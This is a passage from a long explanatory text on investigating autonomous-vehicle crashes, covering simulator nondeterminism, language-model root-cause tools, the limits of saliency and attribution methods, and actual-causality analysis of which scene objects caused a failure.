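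| Run | Braking begins after | Distance covered by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | Hits her at 24 km/h |
| Correct object list, original planner | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | Stops 16.6 m short of her |
| Original object list, ideal planner | 1.4 s | 19.4 m | Hits her at 18 km/h |

The ideal planner brakes as soon as a pedestrian appears on the list, but only 10.6 metres remain by then and the crash still happens. Perfect perception prevents the crash, so the answer to question 2 is the perception stage.

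This conclusion depends on what counts as a correct output. The correct perception output is a matter of fact, because there was a woman in the road, but the correct planning output depends on the specification. A planner that slowed down for every post would also have saved her, but hardly any developer would specify one.

The result is also ambiguous when two modules fail only in combination. In the earlier variant, with a detection confidence of 40 per cent and a planner threshold of 50, either raising the confidence or lowering the threshold prevents the crash. Further runs cannot determine which module the developers should change, because that is a question about the design.

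Shaw and colleagues describe two tools from 2024 that automate parts of this search. DVCA re-runs a scenario in simulation to find the module responsible for a violation and then the message that caused it. ROCAS reduces the scene to the road users that triggered the accident, then looks for the module output that first differs from a reference run. Shaw and colleagues consider DVCA limited because it assumes that a failure comes from a single module, while an error in one module can travel through several others before anything visible happens.

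In an end-to-end system without an object list, an engineer can only replace the planned path and confirm that a different one would have avoided the crash. In a modular end-to-end design, the engineer could try to correct the learned numbers passed between the parts, if anyone knows what the correct numbers would be.

### How often simulated drives turn out differently

Re-simulation is subject to every cause of variation that affects a replay, plus those the simulator adds. Many driving simulators use game engines, whose designers put smooth graphics ahead of repeatability. Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine, and found that vehicles and pedestrians strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path when the same scene ran repeatedly. The deviation stayed within one centimetre only when the computer used no more than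 75 per cent of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision.

The effect on test results varies widely between studies. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of tests had changing outcomes, depending on what counted as a failure. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same end-to-end driving system. In 96 of them (43.6 per cent), the number or type of violations changed from run to run. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the same happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The MetaDrive tests used different driving software and scenarios, so the figures do not show how much of the gap is due to the simulators.

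Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for when the runs began to diverge. Runs diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios, and in 217 of them they did so within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the simulator does not start each run in exactly the same state. These small differences then grow. In one scenario, a car in the next lane cut in ahead of the automated car in some runs and was still behind it in others, and ten runs produced six different outcomes. Collisions with vehicles varied much more than collisions with pedestrians, perhaps because fewer scenarios involved a pedestrian. Osikowicz and colleagues add that a known fault in CARLA's collision detection may account for some of the variation.

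Huai and colleagues found a similar problem with Apollo. Of 658 simulated collisions, only 471 recurred in all nine reruns, whereas replaying the planner reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. The replay is reliable because it runs only the planner. This also limits what it proves, because a planner given a wrong object list will repeat a plan that leads to a collision.

An investigator should therefore run every re-simulation many times, with and without the change. Suppose 20 per cent of runs with the original software end in a crash, as in the red-light scenario. If the engineer corrects the object list and the next ten runs are free of crashes, that is only weak evidence that the correction worked. Even if it had no effect, the probability of ten runs without a crash would be 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. Fourteen runs are needed to bring that below 5 per cent.

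*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree. This helps against quirks of a single simulator, but not if both simulators differ from the real world in the same way.

### Simulated and real sensor data

A simulator can produce identical results each time it repeats a drive and still differ from the real world. Chance and colleagues call this difference the reality gap. For planning and control, the gap consists mainly of errors in tyre grip, braking and the behaviour of other road users. Perception is harder to simulate because the images must also be accurate in the fine detail that video compression removes.

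The dusk accident would be difficult to re-simulate because the error depended on how little the coat stood out from the van. If an artist builds the street in a game engine, the simulated coat may reflect slightly more light than the real one did, and the detector may recognise the woman immediately. The simulation would then run without a crash, and the engineer could not tell whether the software or the picture made the difference. The engineer can avoid this problem by bypassing the cameras and feeding object lists straight to the planner. That is enough for the comparison in the table above, but it cannot test whether a new detector would have detected her.

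Scene reconstruction builds the simulated street from the car's own recordings, to make it more like the real one. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, blurred, partly transparent blobs. A computer adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until pictures of the blobs match the recorded images. It can then produce pictures from positions where the camera never was, with the light and textures of the real street. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a proprietary simulator of this kind to show how a planner drove before and after retraining.

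Reconstruction works better for testing what would have happened if the car had braked earlier than if it had swerved. A car that brakes earlier stays on the same line, so its cameras pass through positions from which they recorded the street, but at different times. If the car swerves, its cameras view the parked vans from angles that were never recorded, and the computer has to estimate what was there. The woman is hard to reconstruct in both cases because she moved and was visible for only 2.4 seconds, mostly from one side.

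Before changing anything, an engineer can test the reconstruction by driving the virtual car along its original path at its original speed. If the detector again classifies the pedestrian as a post for 1.4 seconds, the reconstruction has probably kept the detail that caused the error. If it classifies the pedestrian correctly, the reconstruction is unsuitable for studying this accident, even if it looks realistic.

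### Research on debugging driving systems

Far more researchers work on provoking failures in driving software than on finding out what caused them. Shaw and colleagues searched for studies of debugging published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 6,641 papers returned, they screened the 2,000 that the database ranked as most relevant and kept 15. The number is small partly because they concentrated on modular systems and left out general research on explaining AI models unless it dealt with driving failures.

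Shaw and colleagues divide debugging into four tasks. Simplification reduces a scenario to what is needed to produce the failure. Localisation finds the faulty module, message or line of code. Explanation describes how and why the failure happened, and repair removes it. Existing simplification methods can remove other cars from a scene, but not pedestrians or parts of the road. Most research is on localisation, and Shaw and colleagues name only three papers that explain failures. No tool can yet automatically trace a failed drive to the responsible lines of code. Even with such a tool, the repair would often be extensive, since an earlier study of bugs in driving software found that a fix changed 104 lines on average.

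Shaw and colleagues classify five of the papers as dealing with systems already in use and seven with systems under development. They consider debugging after deployment a particular gap, but the difference is modest, and the shortage of papers of both kinds is more serious. A road accident investigator also has a harder task than a developer, because the investigator neither wrote the software nor chose what it recorded.

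### Root causes proposed by language models

Some researchers now ask large language models to suggest what caused a failure. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the description of a failed simulated drive, the type of violation and extracts from the recorded data. The model proposed a mechanism, for example that another road user partly blocked the route and the car did not slow down in time. It then suggested variations of the scene, with different weather or road users, in which the same mechanism should cause a failure. Fixed rules turned the suggestions into scenarios for the CARLA simulator, where Autoware drove the car. Two doctoral students judged from the videos and recordings whether the original mechanism had recurred.

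The experiment used 30 failures and six language models. It compared Bug2Scenario with asking the same models for variations from only a scene summary and the type of violation. Each approach produced 180 scenarios. The mechanism clearly recurred in 65 scenarios with Bug2Scenario and in 53 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.104). When Cao and colleagues added cases with only partial evidence of the mechanism, the counts rose to 99 and 80, and the difference became statistically significant (p = 0.011). For nine failures, no model produced a clear recurrence in the first round. After receiving feedback from the failed attempts, the models produced one for three of the nine, and two further rounds added none.

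Cao and colleagues treat the model's explanation only as a candidate. They warn that it may be incomplete or, if the model lacks data from the drive, may merely fit the type of violation. They also note that the students' judgements could vary and that simulator faults left some recordings incomplete. The experiment tested whether a proposed mechanism could be made to recur, not whether it was the true cause inside Autoware. An investigator could use such a proposal as a list of things to check by replay and module replacement. The experiment used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which are no longer the strongest available, so current ones may do better.

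CorrectAD applies a similar idea to end-to-end planners. GPT-4o receives the camera images with the planned path drawn on them, assigns the failure to the foreground, the background or the weather, and then describes the cause in more detail. A second model generates driving videos that resemble the failures, which are used to train the planner. Ma and colleagues derived the three categories from 27 expert-annotated failures, and they call this use of language models exploratory. The categories are very broad. In the dusk accident, "foreground" would be right because the woman was in front of the car, and "weather" might be defensible because of the poor light, but neither explains why the network failed to react to her.

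The reported success rate also needs correcting. Ma and colleagues write that CorrectAD fixed 62.5 per cent of failures on a public data set, but in their detailed count for the planner UniAD, failures fell by 36 per cent, from 22 to 14, over three rounds of training. The 62.5 per cent figure matches the share of the second round's 16 failures that were still unsolved after the third round.

Some evidence suggests that the diagnoses are useful. The planner's average collision rate was 0.31 per cent with generated videos that did not target the diagnosed causes, and 0.19 per cent with videos that did. These rates come from checking planned paths against recorded traffic, so the other road users could not respond to the car. Even a real improvement would not confirm the diagnosis of any single failure. If a planner had failed in the rain, for example, extra training scenes in the rain could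 help it whatever the internal fault was.

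## Tracing a network's output to parts of its input

An engineer who has replayed the dusk accident knows that the detector outputs the label "post" for the recorded images. Researchers have developed attribution methods to find out which parts of an input were responsible for such an output, as part of question 3 asks. These methods score each part of the input for its contribution. Software usually displays the scores for a camera image as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Much of the trouble with heat maps arises because "contribution" can mean several things.

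### The gradient

The simplest method uses the gradient. Let f(x) be the detector's score for "post", where x is the list of pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The gradient consists of one derivative for each pixel:

∂f/∂xᵢ

This derivative is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i changes slightly and the other pixels stay the same. If the derivative is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. A computer can calculate all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, but it needs the network's weights, so an investigator depends on the manufacturer for them.

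The gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the recorded input. For example, the unit max(0, 2a − 3b) from the first section has an output of 0 at a = 1 and b = 1. Both derivatives are also 0, because a slight change in either input leaves the output at 0. But b still matters, since lowering it from 1 to 0 would raise the output to 2. The gradient can also be close to zero when a score has levelled off near its maximum, which researchers call saturation. If a detector's score for a post is almost at its maximum, the gradient may be close to zero at every pixel.

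Gradient maps also tend to look noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Another, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of the Grad-CAM map covered 16 by 16 pixels, too coarse to separate one finger from the next. Suppose the car's front camera covers 120 degrees and the software shrinks its image to 960 pixels wide. A woman 30 metres away is then about 26 pixels tall and 8 wide, so at least half of any 16-by-16 cell that contained her would show the van or the street.

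### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes larger changes to the image and does not need the weights. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the program divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the model on each altered image. It then fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate g is the one that minimises

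Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered images z. For each one, z′ is a list with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every grey patch, and g(z′) is a weighted sum of these ones and zeros. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more influence to altered images that resemble the original x, where D is the distance between two images and σ sets how fast the influence declines with distance. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the surrogate simple, for instance by limiting it to ten patches.

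Suppose the score for "post" is 0.8 on the full image, 0.3 with the woman's coat greyed out, 0.7 with the kerb greyed out and 0.2 with both greyed out. The surrogate 0.2 + 0.5 × coat + 0.1 × kerb fits all four results exactly, so LIME attributes 0.5 to the coat and 0.1 to the kerb.

In real networks, the effects of separate patches rarely add up so neatly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the image in question, there may be no faithful surrogate of this kind. Greying out patches also cannot reveal causes that lie in the whole picture, such as the sepia tone that leads a model to label a photograph "retro", or the poor light at dusk. Since LIME uses a random sample of altered images, its scores can also differ from run to run, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

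### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, introduced in 2017, avoids the problem of saturation. It compares the image with a baseline, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight path between the two:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x′ is the baseline and x′ᵢ is its value at pixel i. As t goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the recorded image. With a black baseline, the images in between are dimmed copies of the original. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a single input x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, but the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 1, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to x.

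In the dusk accident, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero for every dark pixel if the baseline is black, so the woman's dark coat would receive little attribution even if its darkness caused the error. With a white baseline, the factor would be large for the coat and small for a bright headlamp. This is a serious problem because an investigator could make the coat stand out or fade by choosing the baseline.

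The inventors of Integrated Gradients argued that it was the only method to meet a list of reasonable requirements, or axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves the claim for four different lists of axioms. One axiom is that an input with no effect on the output gets a score of zero. None of the axioms requires the scores to predict what would have happened if the image had been different, which is what an accident investigator usually wants to know.

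### Shapley values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee based SHAP, also from 2017, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

A feature can be a pixel, a patch or a sensor reading, and p is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their recorded values and the others take baseline values. The formula gives the average change in output when i is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Twenty features form about a million sets, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

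When a car's camera and radar both report an obstacle, SHAP gives them the same scores whether the car needs both reports to brake or only one. Braking counts as 1 here, and the baseline is no report. If the car needs both reports, the camera adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its score is one half. If either report is enough, the camera adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is again one half. The radar's score is one half in both cases. Yet if dirt had covered the camera, the car that needs both reports would not have braked, while the other would have.

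### What a heat map shows

In *TuringPAI*, a paper from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to an end-to-end model that plans the next six seconds of driving from seven cameras. They wanted to check whether a version of the model that compresses the camera data relied on the same parts of the scene as the full version. In a left turn by day, the attribution maps highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, they highlighted the traffic light and parts of the vehicle in front. Wu and colleagues call the comparison qualitative and say that the pattern varied between camera views.

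Maps like these show which pixels the planned path depended on, as the method defines dependence. They do not show how those pixels affected the path. A highlighted pedestrian may have made the car slow down, or the network may have classified her as someone waiting at the kerb and kept the car going. The maps also do not show how the network classified an object. In the dusk accident, a map for the label "post" would probably highlight the woman, because the detector found something there, and a map for a correct "pedestrian" label might look much the same.

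*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a paper on interpreting end-to-end driving models, similarly criticises saliency methods for identifying where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. It also criticises them for highlighting only the most prominent influence on a driving decision, which usually has several.

### Opposite behaviours with the same attribution

The two cars with a camera and a radar illustrate a general problem. The central theorem of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the output for the recorded input minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would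 get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

The difficulty arises even with one feature. Let x be the visibility of a pedestrian, where 0 means invisible and 1 means as visible as in the recorded image, and let the output be how strongly the car brakes. Two possible models are f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

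| Visibility x | Braking under f(x) = x | Braking under g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 (recorded) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

A complete method must give visibility a score of 1 − 0 = 1 under both models. But if the pedestrian had worn a slightly lighter coat, raising x to 1.1, the first car would have braked 10 per cent harder and the second 12 per cent less. An investigator who sees only the score cannot tell which would have happened.

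Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem as a hypothesis test. Fix one feature, its recorded value and a range of width δ on either side. The null hypothesis is that within this range the output follows some curve A, for example a rising one. Under the alternative, it follows a different curve B, for example a falling one. The investigator sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject A. The specificity of the test is the probability of keeping A when A is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting A when B is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

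specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary throughout the range and somewhat beyond it, and that the baseline includes values outside the range, as a black image normally does. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow A or B inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Large networks built from units like max(0, 2a − 3b) meet this second condition, but a class of only linear models does not.

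The proof uses two models, one that follows A near the recorded value and one that follows B. Adjusting the slopes of their straight pieces outside the range gives both models the same attribution, so any rule based on the attribution alone must treat them alike. If the rule rejects A with probability q, its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity is at most q.

The network in a real car might be easier to interpret than the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight public data sets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three contained small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. For each data set, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 examples. They used these attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output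 was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked the predictions by varying the feature in 20 steps and running the network at each step.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. The image tests were harsher than most practical uses because each feature was a single pixel, whereas an investigator would be more interested in a whole object, such as a coat. None of the eight data sets involved driving.

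### Reliable or robust, but not both

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some continuous models, no attribution method, including the gradient and LIME, can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change of limited size to the input would alter the output by a required amount, its scores point towards such a change. They use the word "recourse" because they have in mind people who want to reverse a decision about themselves. A method is robust if its scores never jump when the input changes only slightly.

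The example of the coat and the van shows why. Let x be the brightness of the coat minus that of the van behind it, and suppose the detector's score for "pedestrian" is x², since a coat can stand out by being either lighter or darker. The investigator asks which change in the coat's brightness, of at most 1, would raise the score by at least 0.5. Making the coat lighter by 1 raises the score by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. Making it darker by 1 is enough if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be positive when x is above 0.25, where only lightening works, and negative when x is below −0.25, where only darkening works. If the attribution varies continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between, and so indicate no change where either change would work.

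The dusk accident lies in this region because the coat hardly differed from the van. A reliable method would have to output either "lighter" or "darker", and a little camera noise could reverse the output. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could instead report every direction that works. Where that is not possible, they would give up robustness first. This seems right for accidents too, since the investigator has only one input to explain. But an unstable map might change if the engineer computes it from compressed video.

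Their experiments also show how much the methods can disagree. They used a program that accepts a passport-style photo if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. On a rejected photo in which the two were about equally bright, LIME with hand-drawn patches gave every pixel a large positive score. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, while the gradient methods and LIME with automatic patches gave zeros. Darkening the background would have got the photo accepted, but none of the maps showed this.

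### Heat maps of networks with random weights

Years before these theorems, experiments cast doubt on some heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. Randomising all the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that explains its behaviour should change completely.

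The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps of Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the Integrated Gradients maps of those networks still looked plausible.

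Failing such a test is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to detectors, the type of network that failed in the dusk accident. In the sign-language study, maps from an improved version of Grad-CAM became nearly uniform when the weights were randomised, as they should. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, and the map may still misrepresent that dependence.

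### Recent tests on driving models

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on driving models in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*. They divided the images from six cameras into patches and looked for those that nearly preserve the planned path when all others are hidden, but change it a lot when removed. They applied the method to three end-to-end planners, including UniAD, on recordings of real traffic. When they removed patches in order of their scores, UniAD's path diverged from the original much faster than with RISE, an older method that uses random masks. Their method scored 0.15 and RISE scored 0.34 on a measure for which lower is better.

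This supports the order of the patches, but the measure has weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that such scores depend on the size of the removed areas and on what replaces them. A grey rectangle in the road is unusual, so the planner may respond to the rectangle as well as to the loss of what it covers.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the maps could predict dangerous plans. They calculated how concentrated the scores were, both within each camera image and across the six cameras. Given one plan that ran into an obstacle and one that did not, they could use these figures to identify the dangerous plan 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they used RISE instead of their own method, the rate fell to between 64 and 73 per cent, and for one planner a different figure became the best predictor. The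 maps appear to contain some information about risk, but a correlation across thousands of scenes doesn't establish that the map for one collision shows its cause.

Computing one map took about three minutes for the fastest planner and 21 minutes for UniAD. That is far too slow for a warning in a moving car, but fast enough for an investigation after an accident.

Another theoretical limit applies to features that rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels usually do. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which includes a computer-checked proof, no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters when comparing the network in the car with a retrained version, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different pixels of the same coat.

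### Small changes and direct queries

Attribution can still be useful despite these results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is completely reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the braking example, the gradient of g at x = 1 is −1, so it correctly predicts that braking falls when visibility rises. It predicts braking of 0.9 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 0.88. For larger changes, such as from a dark coat to a light one, the gradient can be badly wrong. At x = 0.5 it is +1, which predicts braking of 1.5 at x = 1, where the true value is 1.

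For larger changes, the better approach is to state the question precisely and run the model many times. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature varies within a range δ. The investigator tries n random values in the range and reports an effect if any of them produces a large enough change. This test never reports an effect that does not exist, and it finds a real one with probability

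1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs find the effect 92 per cent of the time. A steeper model needs more runs, about 575 for 90 per cent if L is 100. The number also grows very fast with the number of features: for ten pixels that vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues arrive at roughly 20,000 runs even with L = 1. At 30 images a second that takes 11 minutes, but for every pixel in a coat it would be hopeless.

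An engineer can keep the number of tests manageable by changing one property of the scene instead of varying every pixel. For example, the engineer can lighten the whole coat in 20 steps and run the detector on each version. If the label changes from "post" to "pedestrian" at the third step, the engineer knows how much lighter the coat would have had to be, which a heat map can't show. The engineer can also remove or replace whole objects in the scene. The edits have to look natural, however, because a detector may respond to a visible seam around the coat. These tests show only how the output changes with the input, not how the network arrived at "post".

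### What an investigator may infer from a heat map

A heat map is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose it highlights a bright reflection on the van next to the woman. The engineer can paint out the reflection and run the detector again. If the label changes to "pedestrian", the second run, rather than the map, is the evidence that the reflection contributed to the error. The map helps by sparing the engineer from testing hundreds of other places first.

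If the map highlights the woman and passes two checks, the investigator can infer that the output probably depended on those pixels. First, the map should change substantially when the engineer randomises the network's weights. Second, greying out the highlighted area should affect the output more than greying out other areas of the same size. The investigator cannot infer from the map that the network recognised a person, or that it would have recognised her in a lighter coat.

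If the map does not highlight the woman, an expert can infer almost nothing from this, and cannot claim on that basis that the detector ignored her. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give zero attribution to a feature that has no influence, but they can also give zero to one whose effects cancel out. The gradient can be zero because the detector's output score is saturated, and a black baseline hides the influence of dark pixels.

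Agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods have the properties that the theorem shows to be misleading. The investigator should record the method, baseline and output used to produce a map, so that others can reproduce it. If two experts present conflicting maps, each can name a change to the image that they think would have altered the label, and an engineer can test both claims by running the detector on the changed images.

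## Finding which objects in the scene caused the failure

A heat map covers one output of one network, but a crash usually results from many outputs in a row. Engineers who can re-simulate the drive can test the effect of whole objects rather than pixels. For example, they can remove a parked van from the scene, rerun the drive and see whether the car still crashes. This answers part of question 3, because it links what the system did to what was in front of it. It does not show which part of the system went wrong (question 2) or why developers had built it that way (question 4).

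### The but-for test

The obvious test is the but-for test, under which an object caused the crash if the crash would not have happened without it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) traces this test back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. It works well when an event has a single cause. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tesla on Autopilot that braked hard because it recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. If a simulated car brakes when the billboard is there and drives on when it isn't, the billboard caused the braking.

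The but-for test fails when each of several causes is enough on its own to produce the outcome, which philosophers call over-determination. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either fire alone would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if either one of them had not dropped a match, so by the test neither match caused the fire. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives an example from driving. An automated car waits to turn left at a junction while two cars approach. If engineers remove one of the approaching cars, the automated car still waits for the other, so neither appears to matter.

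The but-for test also gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test. The same could have happened in the dusk accident. Suppose the detector took the woman for a post because her dark coat hardly stood out from the van behind her, and there was a dark hedge behind the van. Without the van, her coat would have been just as hard to make out against the hedge. The van therefore fails the test, even though it was the only background the cameras recorded.

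Lusvarghi and colleagues solve the problem at the junction by adding objects instead of removing them. They start with an empty road, add one object and measure how far this shifts the path that the Autoware software plans for the next five seconds. A car turning at the junction shifted the planned positions by an average of 6.1 metres, while a car that stopped to give way did not shift them at all. But this test misses objects that cause a failure only in combination. If a car can steer around either of two obstacles but not both, adding them one at a time never produces a crash, so a general method has to test combinations.

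### Actual causality

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causality for such cases. It concerns the causes of a specific past event, not general tendencies such as the effect of rain on accident rates.

The theory describes the event with variables and structural equations, each of which determines the value of one variable from the values of others. For the bottle, each variable is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

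Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and not Suzy hits

Bottle breaks = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Whatever made the children throw is background and lies outside the model. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates the other variables.

Halpern later simplified the definition of a cause. As Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set out this modified version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

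1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X changes the outcome while some other variables, or none, keep the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets condition 2.

If no variables are held fixed, condition 2 is the but-for test. In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit, so "Billy hits" was 0. If we keep it at 0 and set "Suzy throws" to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether he throws or not. By the same reasoning, the van was a cause of the detector's error and the hedge was not, provided the model has a variable for the background that the cameras recorded.

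In the arsonist example, the forest still burns if the first match is removed and the second stays lit. Only removing both matches saves the forest, so the pair is the actual cause. By convention, Halpern also counts each part of a cause as a cause.

These results depend on the model. Without variables for which rock hit, the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws, and the model does not distinguish between the two throws. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage because people can then argue about which model represents the event better. For example, a model must include a variable such as the side on which the bullet entered to show which of two gunmen fired the fatal shot. The definition itself is still disputed. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that both main versions violate a principle that such theories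 should respect, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) added a measure of a cause's degree of responsibility, which does not imply guilt. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, the degree is 1 for each voter on the winning side.

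### From pixels to obstacles

Researchers first used the theory to explain image classifiers. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presented ReX, a program that looks for a small set of pixels that still produces the original label when a mask covers all the others. A team from King's College London and Rice University extended the approach to a simulated car in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, June 2026). In their simple simulator, LiteRacer, the car follows a track with round obstacles on it, and a neural network turns the car's laser scans into steering and acceleration. The method requires engineers to re-run the simulation many times but not to look inside the network.

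Each obstacle has a mask variable, which is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if the engineer has removed it. The outcome is 1 if the drive ends in the same failure as the original drive, and 0 otherwise. Removing an obstacle leaves an ordinary stretch of track, whereas greying out part of an image makes it look unnatural.

A drive differs from a picture in ways that could produce wrong explanations. An engineer cannot remove the track's shape and width, so they stay fixed in every explanation, and the search can never identify a sharp bend as a cause.

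Only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash can be part of an explanation, since the others could not have influenced the car. Undetected obstacles still affect the search, because when the search removes some obstacles, the car may get past the original crash site and hit something further along the track.

Engineers must also define what counts as the same failure. In one of the team's examples, when an obstacle was removed, the car crashed into a different one instead. If every crash counted as the same failure, the search could return an explanation of the wrong crash. If only an identical path counted, the slightest deviation would be a new outcome and no explanation would exist. Elimelech and colleagues therefore treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. This distinction serves the same purpose as the variables that record whose rock hit the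 bottle.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

Let V be the set of all obstacles in the original scene. Let F(S) be 1 if the original failure recurs when only the obstacles in S are on the track, and 0 otherwise.

- S is a sufficient explanation if F(S) = 1 and F(T) = 0 for every smaller set T within S.
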